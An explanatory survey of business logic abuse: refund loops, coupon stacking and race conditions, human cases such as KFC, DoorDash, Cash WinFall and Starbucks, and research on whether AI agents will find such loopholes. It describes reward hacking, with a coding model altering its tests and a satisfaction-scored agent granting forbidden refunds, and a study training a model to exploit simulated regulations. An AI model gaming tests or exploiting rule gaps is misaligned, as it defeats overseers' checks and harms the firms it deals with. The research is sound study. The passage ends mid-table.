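# Business logic abuse by and against AI agents

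## How business logic abuse differs from exploiting a code flaw

Business logic abuse means taking value from a firm through its own refund, discount, booking or account procedures, using operations that its systems accept but that the firm did not intend to allow in that order, number or combination. For example, a customer might return a jacket and get back more than it cost because the shop's software calculates refunds from the wrong price. The customer has not broken into anything, and the software has worked as programmed at each step. An AI agent, which is a language model that takes actions such as booking or paying on someone's behalf, may look for such a loophole for a customer, and another may approve the refund for the shop.

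Business logic is the set of rules a firm's systems and staff use to decide who may buy, book, cancel, return or claim what, and when. O'Reilly's *Business Logic Vulnerabilities*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes these rules from general application logic. Displaying an image or making a network call works in much the same way on every website. But a rule that passengers may cancel a reservation only up to 24 hours before the booked time is specific to the business that made it, so a flaw in that rule may exist nowhere else.

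Each of these rules has an intended version, which is what the firm meant to allow, and an enforced version, which is what its systems or staff check. PortSwigger's *Examples of business logic vulnerabilities*, teaching material from a maker of security-testing tools, describes a shop that takes 10% off orders above $1,000. The shop intends to reward large orders, but its software checks the total only when it applies the discount. A customer who then removes items can keep the discount on an order that no longer qualifies. Abuse exploits the difference between the intended and enforced rules, which an outsider often cannot see. If a checkout accepts two coupons, for example, the shop may have meant to allow it or may have failed to prevent it.

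*Refunded but Rewarded* (Rashid and Rath, 2026), a study of card cashback schemes, defines reward abuse as systematic, intentional exploitation that goes beyond the scheme's design while using legitimate accounts and nominally valid transactions. This definition excludes ordinary fraud, such as using a stolen card or falsely reporting a missing parcel, and casual deal hunting within the published terms.

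### Three forms in toy numbers

Suppose a shop lists a coat at $100. A customer uses a $30 coupon to buy it for $70, then returns it. The refund software looks up the list price and pays out $100, leaving the customer $30 ahead. If the coupon can be reused, the customer can repeat the cycle ten times and gain $300. This is a refund loop, a repeatable cycle of purchase and refund that returns more value than the customer paid. It breaks the rule that total refunds on an order never exceed total payments for it. Such a rule is called an invariant, meaning a condition that must always hold.

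Coupon stacking means combining discounts that the firm meant customers to use alone or only once. Suppose a customer has a $100 order, a welcome code for 20% off and a seasonal voucher for $25 off. The marketing department intends customers to use only one of the two discounts, so the order should cost at least $75. The checkout examines each code separately, finds that both are genuine and in date, and applies both, which reduces the price to $80 and then to $55. The arithmetic is correct, but the order breaks the invariant that no order carries more than one discount from a mutually exclusive set.

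The last form, a race condition, occurs when a system handles two requests at nearly the same time and checks each before the other takes effect. Say an account holds $50 of store credit, and two requests arrive together, each for a $50 purchase. The system reads the $50 balance for both requests before deducting anything, so it approves both, and $50 of credit buys $100 of goods. The invariant is that total spending never exceeds total credit. A simpler test for negative balances would miss the error if each request subtracts $50 from the $50 it read and records the result, because the account ends at zero.

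Rashid and Rath give the refund invariant a more general form for cashback. They define a customer's net spend as all settled purchases minus everything refunded on them, and net reward as the current reward balance plus whatever the customer has already redeemed. A scheme has what they call reward integrity if, for every customer,

net reward ≤ f(net spend, promotion rules),

where f stands for the published rates and caps. With plain 1% cashback, $200 of purchases earns $2. After a full refund the net spend is zero and so is the entitlement. Cashing out the $2 beforehand changes nothing, because redeemed rewards still count. Their second condition is that the inequality must hold again within some bounded time after any refund, which leaves room for systems that settle their accounts overnight. A monitor that raised the alarm at every momentary breach would therefore produce false positives,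 that is, honest customers or transactions wrongly flagged as abusive.

### Why ordinary scanners miss it

Exploiting a code flaw often means sending a program input that its programmers failed to guard against. In an SQL injection, for instance, the attacker types database commands into a form field and the site runs them. Vulnerability scanners look for known signs of such flaws. Fuzzers feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs while a monitor called a sanitizer reports any forbidden event. *Anota* (Wang, Görz and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works so well for memory-handling errors because they are wrong in any program, so the tool doesn't need to know what the program is for.

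A $100 refund can be right for one order and wrong for another, even though the two requests look the same. In both cases, every input is valid, the server replies normally and nothing crashes. A generic tool could perhaps include a rule that refunds can't exceed payments, since hardly any shop means to pay back more than it took. But each shop decides for itself whether two discounts can be combined, so someone has to give the tool that rule.

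The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, once concluded from this that nobody could automate tests of business logic. *Testing for business logic*, an archived chapter of its testing guide, called such testing "a manual art". That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Anota*, Wang and colleagues let developers write a program's intended behaviour into it as short annotations, had a monitor turn any breach into a crash, and then ran an ordinary fuzzer. The combination reproduced 43 known vulnerabilities and found 22 new ones, because the annotations gave the fuzzer written rules to test against. It is less clear how far the result applies to coupons and refunds, since the paper's worked example is a filter for blocked web addresses that fails on oddly formatted input. Few business owners would call that business logic, and people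 across the field disagree about what the term covers.

### The classifications and the two senses of the term

The oldest of the three main classifications still reflects that disagreement. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software weaknesses. Entry 840, *Business Logic Errors*, dates from 2011 and groups eight of them. One is the failure to limit an action to a single use, as when a customer redeems the same coupon twice. Another is the failure to enforce the order of steps in a workflow, which is where Rashid and Rath classify their refund flaws. A third lets a user get past an authorization check by changing the key that identifies a record. MITRE forbids labelling real vulnerabilities as CWE-840 itself, because the entry is only a grouping to help people browse the catalogue. MITRE also notes a debate over whether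 these weaknesses are a new kind of problem or variations on well-known principles such as access control and the order of operations.

OWASP defines the term more strictly in *Business logic vulnerability*. It attributes most security problems to a broken or missing control, such as a password check. A business logic vulnerability is a way of using an application's "legitimate processing flow" that harms the organization, as when a shop hands over goods before it has verified the payment. Cracking passwords does not qualify. OWASP objects to classifying whatever a scanner cannot find as business logic, and suggests as a rule of thumb that a vulnerability may be a business logic problem if one must truly understand the business to understand it. The page has limited authority because an archived copy was last revised in August 2015 and is marked as an unfinished draft.

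Ten years later OWASP published a much wider list, the Business Logic Abuse Top 10. Novikov (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Business Logic Abuse*, a conference abstract by one of the people behind the project, traces it to developers who kept asking where race conditions and business workflows belonged in OWASP's other lists. The project models an application as a set of states with permitted moves between them, and sorts abuses by which part of that structure fails. Williams (2025), in *OWASP unveils first top 10 business logic abuse threats list*, also reports a practical demand for the list. One contributor, an engineer at a financial institution, complained that the card industry's security standard now requires firms to stop business logic abuse, while no standard list of the attacks exists. Williams's ten classes include skipped steps, repeated operations and race conditions, but also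 "Missing Roles and Permission Checks". The wording has not settled, and *OWASP Top 10 Business Logic Abuse*, a version from Wallarm, the security firm Novikov heads, puts the overuse of limited actions such as coupons and refunds first and broken access control ninth.

Business logic abuse has a narrow and a broad sense, which differ on whether missing permission checks count. The narrow sense covers only cases where the system works as its designers specified, but the specification allows something they did not foresee. Rashid and Rath use the narrow sense and stress that their attacker stays within the role of an authorized user throughout. The broad sense also covers cases where the system lets a person do what the specification forbids. The usual example is a missing authorization check, where the system fails to verify that the person making a request is entitled to act on the record.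 For instance, a customer asks to cancel booking 1234, which belongs to a stranger, and the system cancels it.

Researchers who use the broad sense do so because a tester must know an application's own rules to recognise an authorization flaw. In *Anota*, Wang and colleagues count authorization among the weaknesses that a tool cannot recognise without knowing those rules. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) treats broken access control as fundamentally a logic vulnerability, because an access that is a violation in one application may be legitimate in another. For example, a bank customer should not be able to open a stranger's file, but doing so may be part of a nurse's job.

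The argument for the narrow sense depends on where the mistake lies. An older textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Seeking Design Flaws*, distinguishes a bug, a local slip in carrying out a sound design, from a flaw in the design itself. The cancelled booking is a bug by that test. Everyone at the firm knew that customers may cancel only their own bookings, the rule is much the same across the industry, and a programmer forgot to apply it. Calling this business logic abuse gives an old problem a new name, as OWASP complains on its definition page.

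Both tests are reasonable, but they give very different results. Wang and colleagues class 27 of the 40 most dangerous software weaknesses in MITRE's ranking as business logic vulnerabilities. OWASP defines the term more narrowly and considers such vulnerabilities far less common than the items in its general top ten. A column by a security vendor's executive in Cybersecurity Magazine uses the term even more broadly, applying it to a campaign of mass login attempts from more than 11 million internet addresses on the grounds that each attempt was a valid request. Such a campaign is close to password guessing, which OWASP expressly excludes.

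The boundary of the narrow sense is also unclear. If the coat shop's specification said "refund the list price", the $30 loss is a design flaw and belongs to the narrow sense. If the specification said "refund the amount paid" and the programmer's code looked up the wrong figure, the same loss is a bug, but the customer cannot tell the difference. Race conditions are hard to classify too. The code fails to apply a sound written rule that the balance must cover the purchase, which suggests a code flaw. Yet the customer sends only permitted requests about their own account, and OWASP's *Business Logic Security*, a chapter of its standard for verifying applications, places race conditions under business logic.

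The answer to whether AI agents can find such openings depends on which sense of the term is used. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broad sense in its benchmark, AnonVul, and the agents tested on it found authorization flaws more often than workflow flaws. A success rate from a test full of missing permission checks may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents would find ways to abuse refunds and coupons. The following sections label evidence as narrow or broad, and label race conditions separately.

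### AI agents and reward hacking

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as booking, paying or refunding. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it) and a set of tools. A customer-side agent acts for a firm's customer, for example by looking for a cheap fare or pressing a refund claim. A firm-side agent acts for the firm, and may change bookings or issue refunds with little or no human review. The paper points out that conventional software fixes its business rules in code, whereas a firm-side agent has some of them only as sentences in its prompt, which the model interprets again in each conversation. The enforced rule was stable in the toy cases, but a firm-side agent may follow a rule with one customer and break it with the next, depending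 on how each phrases the request.

Reward hacking, a related problem in machine learning, means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. Developers train models by scoring their behaviour, and a score can differ from its purpose much as an enforced rule can differ from the intended one. A coding model that earns points when its program passes a set of tests can earn them by altering the tests. A firm-side agent scored on customer satisfaction could grant refunds that the firm's policy forbids, even if no customer has tried to cheat. A model that games its training score will not necessarily game a shop's coupons. Whether it does depends on its capability, which is what it can do when instructed, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. A tester can measure capability by ordering the model to find a way round a refund rule. To measure propensity,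 the tester has to give the model an ordinary shopping errand without mentioning loopholes and watch what it does.

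## Documented human cases: refunds, coupons and race conditions

In the nine main cases below, which date from 2005 to 2026, people profited from gaps between intended and enforced rules. The evidence comes from prosecutors, courts, a state inspector general, journalists and, in one case, the security researcher who found the flaw. No AI agent took part in any of them. Several also involved lies or stolen access, which makes them weaker evidence of what someone can gain through permitted operations alone. The public record also overrepresents schemes large enough to reach a court or a newspaper, and would omit a shopper who quietly reuses a coupon every month.

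### Refund and order loops

In April 2018 a university student from Jiangsu, in eastern China, found a way to get free meals through KFC's mobile app. KFC also took orders through an account on WeChat, a messaging service. It meant each voucher to be either spent on a meal or refunded. But according to Information Age, an Australian computing magazine, the app accepted vouchers that the customer had refunded or cancelled through WeChat. The customer then had both the meal and the voucher, and could repeat the process.

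Sixth Tone's *Students Jailed for Exploiting KFC App Glitch* (2021) reports that the student, surnamed Xu, sold discounted meals and told four classmates about the glitch. By October 2018 he had cost KFC's Chinese operator 58,000 yuan. His classmates had each cost it between 8,900 and 47,000 yuan, for a group total of more than 200,000 yuan ($30,700). A Shanghai court convicted all five of fraud and sentenced them to between 15 months and two and a half years in prison. It is unclear how the company noticed. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, notes that Chinese media did not explain how the police caught the five, and Sixth Tone mentions only that Xu turned himself in and paid compensation. Sixth Tone does not describe any repair to the ordering system.

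The court blamed "asynchronous data processing", and Information Age calls the fault a data syncing error rather than a software bug. The fault resembles a race condition because two records of the same voucher disagreed, but a person could exploit it by manually switching between two apps. Xu and his classmates used their own accounts and ordinary functions, so the case fits the narrow sense of business logic abuse fairly well.

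A fraud that used a similar cycle took far more money from DoorDash, an American food delivery company. DoorDash is supposed to pay a driver once for each delivered order. *Former Delivery Driver Pleads Guilty To Defrauding San Francisco Food Delivery Company* (2025), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes how the conspirators placed expensive orders, assigned them to driver accounts they controlled and reported deliveries that never happened. After DoorDash paid, they changed the order's status from "delivered" back to "in process" and collected again. Each round usually took less than five minutes, and they repeated it hundreds of times for many of the orders.

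DoorDash's software would pay for the same order again after someone reopened it, a logic flaw that breaks the invariant of one delivery payment per order. But the conspirators could reopen orders only because they had an employee's credentials, and they had also created fraudulent customer and driver accounts. The case therefore combines insider fraud with business logic abuse. It ran from November 2020 to February 2021 and cost DoorDash more than $2.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced*. All five defendants pleaded guilty, and the longest sentence was 25 months. The prosecutors credit an FBI investigation, but they do not explain what first raised suspicion or what DoorDash changed.

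A 17-year-old made 11,900 false refund claims on a Chinese cosmetics platform. The platform meant to refund customers who sent their goods back, but it paid once a customer had entered a courier's tracking number, and he entered fake ones. He bought the goods through several accounts and resold them on second-hand sites. The Star's *China teen makes fraudulent returns on cosmetics platform, profiting US$570,000 from resale* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, values the goods at 4.76 million yuan (about $680,000), or 400 yuan per order. The platform went to the police in March 2024, and a Shanghai court sentenced him to six years in prison in July 2025. The Star does not report when he began.

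Each of those claims contained a lie, so Rashid and Rath's definition would exclude the case as ordinary fraud. The extent of the fraud still depended on the gap in the rules, because the platform paid before it knew whether a parcel had arrived. In April 2025 the major Chinese shopping platforms cancelled or limited their "refund only" option, which had let buyers get their money back without returning anything. Sellers had complained that platforms used easy refunds to attract buyers and left sellers with the problems. The Star does not link that change to the teenager's case.

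Some buyers have since used AI to fake evidence for refund claims. Li (2025), in *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim*, describes a customer in southern China who bought eight live crabs and sent the seller AI-generated images and videos showing six of them dead. The seller refunded 195 yuan ($27), and police later detained the buyer for eight days. A person planned this fraud and used AI only to produce the evidence, so the case shows little about what an agent would do with a refund policy.

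### Coupons, gift subscriptions and a lottery

Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping platform known for group discounts, lost money to a coupon error overnight on 20 January 2019. The coupon was worth 100 yuan (about $15), and users found they could claim as many as they liked, free or for 0.4 yuan each. *Golden Fleecers* (Tan, 2019) reports that some people stockpiled several thousand and spent them on phone credit and virtual coins. Administrators discovered the error the next morning, and by noon the company had voided every unspent coupon.

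Pinduoduo's explanations of the gap do not quite match. According to Caixin Global's *China's Pinduoduo Reports Theft Worth Millions of Yuan* (2019), the company said it had designed the voucher exclusively for a dating show, and that criminals obtained the QR code and spread it on social media. China Daily reports a statement that the thieves had used an expired coupon. Pinduoduo denied having a systemic security flaw and blamed a loophole in its operating rules, but did not describe the loophole. The case fits the broad sense of business logic abuse if the system failed to check who was eligible, and the narrow sense if the promotion's terms left the coupon open to everyone.

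Estimates of the loss also varied widely. Sixth Tone's *E-Commerce App Loses ‘Tens of Millions’ From Coupon Glitches* reported the company's same-day estimate of "tens of millions" of yuan, while rumours on social media reached 20 billion. Pinduoduo then put its actual loss below 10 million yuan ($1.48 million), or fewer than 100,000 coupons at face value. Its first figure may count the coupons that people claimed, and its second those they spent before the company froze the rest. Pinduoduo repaired the fault, reported it to the police and promised not to hold ordinary shoppers accountable.

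Fu Liang, a technology analyst, told Caixin Global that a flood of orders in the middle of the night should have set off an alarm. Pinduoduo pointed out that the incident fell in the sales season before Chinese New Year, when it normally issues large numbers of coupons. A limit on total coupon volume might therefore have set off false alarms during a legitimate sale, although a limit on coupons per customer would have caught anyone who held thousands.

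The lawful case is Cash WinFall, which the Massachusetts State Lottery introduced in 2004. The game capped its jackpot at $2 million, whereas most lotteries let an unclaimed jackpot keep growing. If nobody won at that level, the money "rolled down" into the smaller prizes and made them five to ten times bigger. Matching five of the six numbers normally paid $4,000, but in a roll-down week it could pay more than $40,000. For a few days every three months or so, a ticket was worth more on average than its $2 price.

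James Harvey, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noticed this in January 2005. According to The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012), he was looking for a final-term project and had planned to compare two larger lotteries, but within a few days he worked out that this game could be profitable. In a small trial that February, his group won $3,000 from $1,000 worth of tickets. Small bets remained risky despite the favourable average return, because a player with too few tickets might not win any of the larger prizes. The betting groups calculated that if they bought at least $600,000 worth of tickets, they would very probably win back 15% to 20% more than they spent.

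The Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall’s flaws* (2012) reports the findings of the state's inspector general, Gregory Sullivan. Over seven years the groups spent $40 million on tickets and won an estimated $48 million. The MIT group accounted for $17 million to $18 million of the spending and at least $3.5 million of the profit. In August 2010 it bought 700,000 tickets, enough to push the jackpot to $2 million and cause a roll-down by itself, which lottery officials had believed impossible. It then cashed 860 of the 983 winning tickets worth $600 or more.

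Whether this counts as abuse depends on which rule one examines. The Massachusetts Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* summarizes Sullivan's conclusion that the game's design "worked as intended", that every player had the same odds and that the lottery made a profit. On that view, the syndicates merely played well. But the lottery also limited each terminal to $5,000 in ticket sales a day. Officials waived this limit for the shops the syndicates used, and some shop owners let syndicate members operate the terminals themselves. The syndicates' profits depended on a volume of betting that the limit would have prevented.

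Lottery officials had known about the syndicates since 2005 but did little until the Boston Globe investigated in 2011. The lottery then stopped granting waivers, cut the daily limit for the game to $2,500 per terminal and suspended the licences of agents who had improperly helped the syndicates. It phased the game out in early 2012. Sullivan found that no official had benefited personally and recommended no further action.

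In 2026 thieves exploited a gap in how gift subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, were sold. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* (2026), drawing on reports in the Guardian and Tom's Guide, explains that the thieves first took over customers' accounts with stolen passwords or hijacked browser sessions. They then used the stored payment cards to buy gift codes, which they resold. Anthropic meant only the account holder to spend money from an account, but its system required less verification to buy a gift than to change the account's details.

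This is another mixed case, because the thieves had stolen the accounts and the gap only made it easier to turn them into money. One subscriber on a $20-a-month plan found two charges of $200. A third attempt failed because it required extra confirmation, which suggests that a stronger check might have stopped the first two as well. Another user reported ten payments of £18. PYMNTS does not report a total loss. Customers noticed the charges on their card statements and discussed them on Reddit. Anthropic said it was adding protections.

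### Race conditions and credit

In 2015, security researcher Egor Homakov found a race condition in the part of Starbucks's website that let customers transfer money between gift cards. A transfer was supposed to move no more than the balance of the first card. According to an account published by his firm, Sakurity (2015), Homakov bought three $5 cards and tried to make the site process the same transfer twice. He succeeded on the sixth attempt, which raised his total balance from $15 to $20.

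Homakov then spent $16.70 at a Starbucks to prove that the extra money was real, and paid in $10 from his own bank card to cover the $1.70 difference, so the loss was trivial. He suggested that a criminal could have made a couple of million dollars, but called this a "wild guess", and it assumed that Starbucks did not track the total on its cards. Schneier (2015), in *Race Condition Exploit in Starbucks Gift Cards*, stresses that such attacks are unreliable, but sees no reason why Homakov could not have continued indefinitely.

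Starbucks learned of the flaw only because Homakov reported it, and he found reporting it harder than the test itself. A support worker told him there was no way to reach the technical department. An email he sent on 23 March went unanswered until 29 April. Once he found someone who would act, the company fixed the flaw in about ten days. A Starbucks employee then phoned him and spoke of "fraud" and "malicious actions". SecurityWeek's *Researcher Says Starbucks Threatened Him Over Gift Card Exploit* also reported that the company seemed unhappy with how he had tested the flaw.

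The loophole at Robinhood, an American stock-trading app, was a credit calculation error, not a race condition. For $5 a month, Robinhood let customers trade on margin, using money borrowed from the firm. How much they could borrow was supposed to depend on their own capital. In late October 2019, some customers bought shares with borrowed money and sold options on them, contracts that let someone else buy the shares later at a fixed price. The app wrongly counted the value of those options as the customers' own capital, so each loan let them borrow more.

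The Los Angeles Times' *Robinhood traders discovered a glitch that gave them 'infinite leverage'* (2019) reports that one trader boasted of a $1 million position on a $4,000 deposit. Another turned $2,000 into $50,000 of purchasing power, lost it betting against Apple's shares and posted the video on YouTube. The trick spread through the Reddit forum WallStreetBets. According to Business Insider, members were competing within days to borrow the most, and one compiled a list of the largest positions. Kaczmarek (2020), in a University of Richmond law journal, however, counts only "a handful of amateur investors".

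Robinhood lost money only if a customer's bet failed and the customer could not repay the loan, whereas a shop that refunds too much loses money every time. The Los Angeles Times gives no total, and the error was still there when it published its report on 5 November. Robinhood said it was aware of "isolated situations" and was communicating directly with the customers. As with the earlier example of the coat refund, whether the case belongs to the narrow or the broad sense depends on whether Robinhood's specification was wrong or its programmers misapplied it.

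The "infinite money glitch" at the American bank Chase was mostly an old kind of fraud called cheque kiting. Banks often let customers withdraw part of a deposited cheque before it clears. In August 2024, videos on social media showed Chase customers depositing fake cheques at cash machines and withdrawing the money before the cheques bounced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *The viral ‘Chase bank glitch’ is actually a crime*, calls this "run-of-the-mill fraud". The machines may also have had a fault, since CBS News' *JPMorgan sues customers it says took advantage of "infinite money" glitch* reports that the bank patched a bug within days. But anyone who used the trick had to deposit a cheque they knew to be worthless, so it falls outside both senses of business logic abuse.

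Chase could identify many of the participants because their names were on the bank accounts they used. *JPMorgan is going after even more customers who allegedly cashed in* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the bank won four federal lawsuits, recovered about $580,000 of the $660,000 it sought, and wrote to more than 1,000 customers asking for repayment. In a later suit in Georgia, the bank alleged that someone had deposited a $73,000 cheque and withdrawn $82,000 before it bounced six days later. Rogelberg compares the episode to an August 2023 fault that let Bank of Ireland customers withdraw or transfer more than their accounts held. That case involved no false cheques, and Bank of Ireland told customers they would owe whatever they took.

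### Industry figures and the interests behind them

The main industry estimates cover returned goods and come from firms that sell protection against return fraud or from bodies that represent retailers. Appriss Retail, which sells loss-prevention tools, estimates that American shoppers returned $706 billion worth of merchandise in 2025 and that fraud and abuse accounted for $100 billion of it, or 14.2%. It attributes $86 billion of that $100 billion to abuse and roughly $14 billion, about 2% of all returns, to fraud. *Study: Returns, shrink totaled nearly $800B in 2025* (Russell, 2026) describes the abuse as excessive but legitimate returns.

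That distinction resembles the one between business logic abuse and ordinary fraud, but the categories do not match. Someone who orders five dresses and returns four may count as an abuser in Appriss's data, even if the shop advertises free returns to encourage this. Appriss also describes all $706 billion as "lost", although most of it is honest returns that a shop can often resell. The underlying data include 250 million customer identifiers and show no surge. Appriss Retail's *2024 Consumer Returns in the Retail Industry Report* put the previous year's figure slightly higher, at $103 billion, or 15.14% of returns.

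The other widely quoted estimate comes from the National Retail Federation (NRF), an American trade association, and Happy Returns, a UPS-owned returns company that is testing an AI tool to detect fraudulent returns. Their *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) is based on two surveys, one of consumers and one of e-commerce professionals, according to NJBIA (2025), a New Jersey business association. Retailers expected customers to return 15.8% of annual sales, or $849.9 billion, according to Chain Store Age's *NRF: Consumers expected to return nearly $850B in merchandise in 2025* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites the NRF's finding that 9% of returns are fraudulent, and Knutsson's *AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* (2025) reports an annual loss of $76.5 billion.

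That loss is almost exactly 9% of $849.9 billion, so it is probably one estimate multiplied by another rather than a sum of recorded losses. It is more than five times Appriss's figure for fraud alone. The two sources' figures for fraud and abuse combined are much closer, at $76.5 billion and $100 billion, which suggests that the sources distinguish fraud from abuse differently.

A smaller British figure comes closer to actual cases. *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud* (Singsit, 2026) reports that ReBound, a returns-management firm, identified £29 million ($38 million) of potentially fraudulent returns over 11 months, though some of the customers may have been honest.

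Card disputes raise the same problem. Americans filed 158 million of them in 2025, 29% more than in 2021, and a Bloomberg article described some as "friendly fraud", in which shoppers dispute charges they know are genuine. Toohey (2026), in *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"*, reports the objection that the term is corporate spin and that a dispute is often a customer's only option. The total therefore does not measure how many disputes were dishonest.

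A 2018 report by the technology company Tencent and a Chinese government research academy estimated that more than 1.5 million people in China exploited technical flaws to obtain coupons. Sixth Tone cited the report in its coverage of Pinduoduo. The estimate is the nearest figure here to a measure of the abuse of coupons or other promotions, but it doesn't show how much money these people took, and Tencent has a large online business of its own.

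### Discovery, spread and detection

Several people found their loophole by accident or with modest effort. Xu was ordering a meal, Harvey needed a few days of calculation, and Homakov succeeded on his sixth attempt. These examples make discovery look easier than it is, because people who search and find nothing seldom tell a journalist. Homakov also knew what to look for, since race conditions are common on websites that hold balances or vouchers.

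People then shared most of the loopholes with others. Xu told his classmates, Robinhood's customers posted on a forum, and Chase's customers appeared in videos. Ying Zhang, a biomedical researcher who led one of the Cash WinFall groups, recalled telling everyone he met to put more money into the game. Sharing a loophole lets more people use it, but also makes it public. Some of this sharing has since become organized. In an article for the National Retail Federation (2026), Happy Returns reported from its internal data that organized networks placed nearly one in five fraudulent orders, and that they recruited people and shared "playbooks" through social media.

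Large volumes left clear traces in almost every case, but firms often failed to act on those traces. The cosmetics platform went to the police only after thousands of false claims. Pinduoduo's coupons circulated overnight before anyone intervened. Massachusetts officials approved the extra ticket sales themselves, and a newspaper had to expose the result. Customers noticed the charges at Anthropic, and the researcher reported the flaw at Starbucks.

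Faster losses did not reliably lead to faster detection. The KFC group cost the company about $5,000 a month for six months, while the DoorDash group took more than $600,000 a month and still lasted about four months. Pinduoduo lost up to $1.5 million in roughly half a day, but by then its coupon was all over social media. Publicity seems to explain the quick responses at Pinduoduo and Chase better than the size of the losses does.

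Human time limited several of these schemes. At five minutes a round, repeating one DoorDash order 300 times would take 25 hours. Assuming each of his 11,900 refund claims took five minutes from purchase to form, the teenager spent nearly 1,000 hours on them. The MIT group spent many hours filling out betting slips, and Zhang left his job in 2006 to concentrate on the lottery. Human attention was also a limit, since someone had to notice the mismatch between KFC's two ordering channels or study the rules of a minor lottery game. Software that could search for such flaws and repeat the steps with little human effort would relax these limits.

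The schemes also faced limits other than time. The lottery syndicates needed $600,000 in capital to profit reliably, and they could collect only when the game rolled down, though they could force a rolldown by buying enough tickets. The DoorDash conspirators needed an employee's credentials. The teenager had to receive and resell physical goods, and Chase's customers used accounts in their own names. The lottery already had a daily limit, and the syndicates' dominance ended once officials enforced it.

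## The case that capable agents will find such exploits

Some researchers expect AI agents to find far more of these loopholes than people have. They base this on a general argument about systems of rules, two sets of experiments on language models, and a customer service test in which a model found two ways around an airline's fare rule. The experiments and the airline test were simulations, so the case also depends on whether the results carry over to real firms.

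### Rules as code

*The Coming AI Hackers*, by the American security expert Bruce Schneier (2021), defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Schneier stresses that a hacker in this sense follows the rules while subverting their purpose, and so is not cheating. This is close to the narrow sense of business logic abuse. Schneier's *The Big Idea* lists customer reward programmes among the systems that people hack, and mentions "mileage runs", flights that people take only to collect frequent-flyer miles.

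Schneier's main example is the tax code, which takes a person's finances as input and produces the tax they owe. Like any long program, it contains mistakes. A typing error in a 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and some bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, since nobody could use it to pay less. For years, however, large technology companies combined Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to shift profits to places with little or no tax. That vulnerability, like coupon stacking, came from an interaction between rules, in this case the laws of several countries.

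People find few hacks because the search takes expertise, time, creativity and luck. They also worry about punishment and their reputations. Schneier expects AI to change the speed, scale and scope of hacking. A search that takes people months might take a computer seconds, and software can then use the resulting hacks many times over. He cites DoNotPay, an automated service that had already helped overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. Scope grows as people hand more decisions to AI systems, from loans to bail. *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?* (Schneier, 2023) adds a fourth change, sophistication, such as tax strategies that span several countries.

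An AI system might look for a hack because someone told it to, or find one by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal. Schneier considers the accidental kind more dangerous, because people might never learn it happened. The evidence below mostly concerns capability, which both kinds require.

Some of the newest evidence comes from the law. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find a "substantial number" of vulnerabilities in the German legal system that, as far as they know, nobody had recorded before. They published only a selection that they believed would not cause serious harm. They acknowledge that courts defeat most such exploits by interpreting the law sensibly. An online checkout has no judge and enforces its rules exactly as programmers wrote them, so the argument may be stronger for online shops than for the law.

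On the other hand, a firm can usually change its rules faster than a legislature can. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a proposed category of legal flaws that take effect before any court can respond and are slow to repair. Pinduoduo, by contrast, voided its faulty coupons within hours of discovering the error. But a firm can't fix a flaw it hasn't noticed, and the KFC students used their loophole for six months.

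### Training a model on simulated regulations

The most direct experimental support comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They studied reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. They argue that regulations resemble reward functions because both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and both leave part of their purpose unstated. For example, a government might fund schools according to graduation rates because it wants better teaching, but a school can also raise its rate by pushing out weak students. If training teaches a model to exploit gaps in its reward function, the model might learn to exploit gaps in regulations too.

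To test this, the researchers built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated environments. In 32 of them, they reconstructed real rules on matters such as drug patents, airline tickets and credit cards as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. They removed the amendments that closed the loopholes, which they call patches, and kept them as an answer key. In another 20, they planted loopholes in realistic but invented institutions. The last 20 retell those in fantasy settings, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on its knowledge of real regulations. ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026), which relays a report in the journal Science, mentions credit card reward schemes among the subjects.

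Liu and colleagues mainly trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. They gave it the rules and the scoring criteria and prompted it to get a high score, without mentioning loopholes. It wrote a plan in ordinary prose. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their consequences and calculated a score. Qwen never had access to the list of actions or the rules that determined their consequences.

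The reward for each plan was

R = η + q.

Here η was 1 if the plan obeyed all the rules and beat the best score so far, and 0.5 if it obeyed them without beating that score. The second term, q, ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how the plan ranked against others from the same round. A plan that broke a rule received no reward. The reward therefore favoured plans that kept to the letter of the rules while scoring higher than any earlier plan. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every loophole that had worked and added it to the rules. Each environment had ten rounds of six plans.

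### How many loopholes the model found

The trained model found 61.25% of the known loopholes in the historical environments, and 90.85% of the strategies it produced there matched a known loophole. Liu and colleagues compared it with three methods that used the same number of plans but did not train the model. In the first, the model generated all 60 plans in a single pass. In the second, it generated them in rounds and was given the growing list of patches. The third, evolutionary search, repeatedly combined and altered the most successful plans.

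| Share of known loopholes found | Historical | Invented institutions | Fantasy settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no training | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
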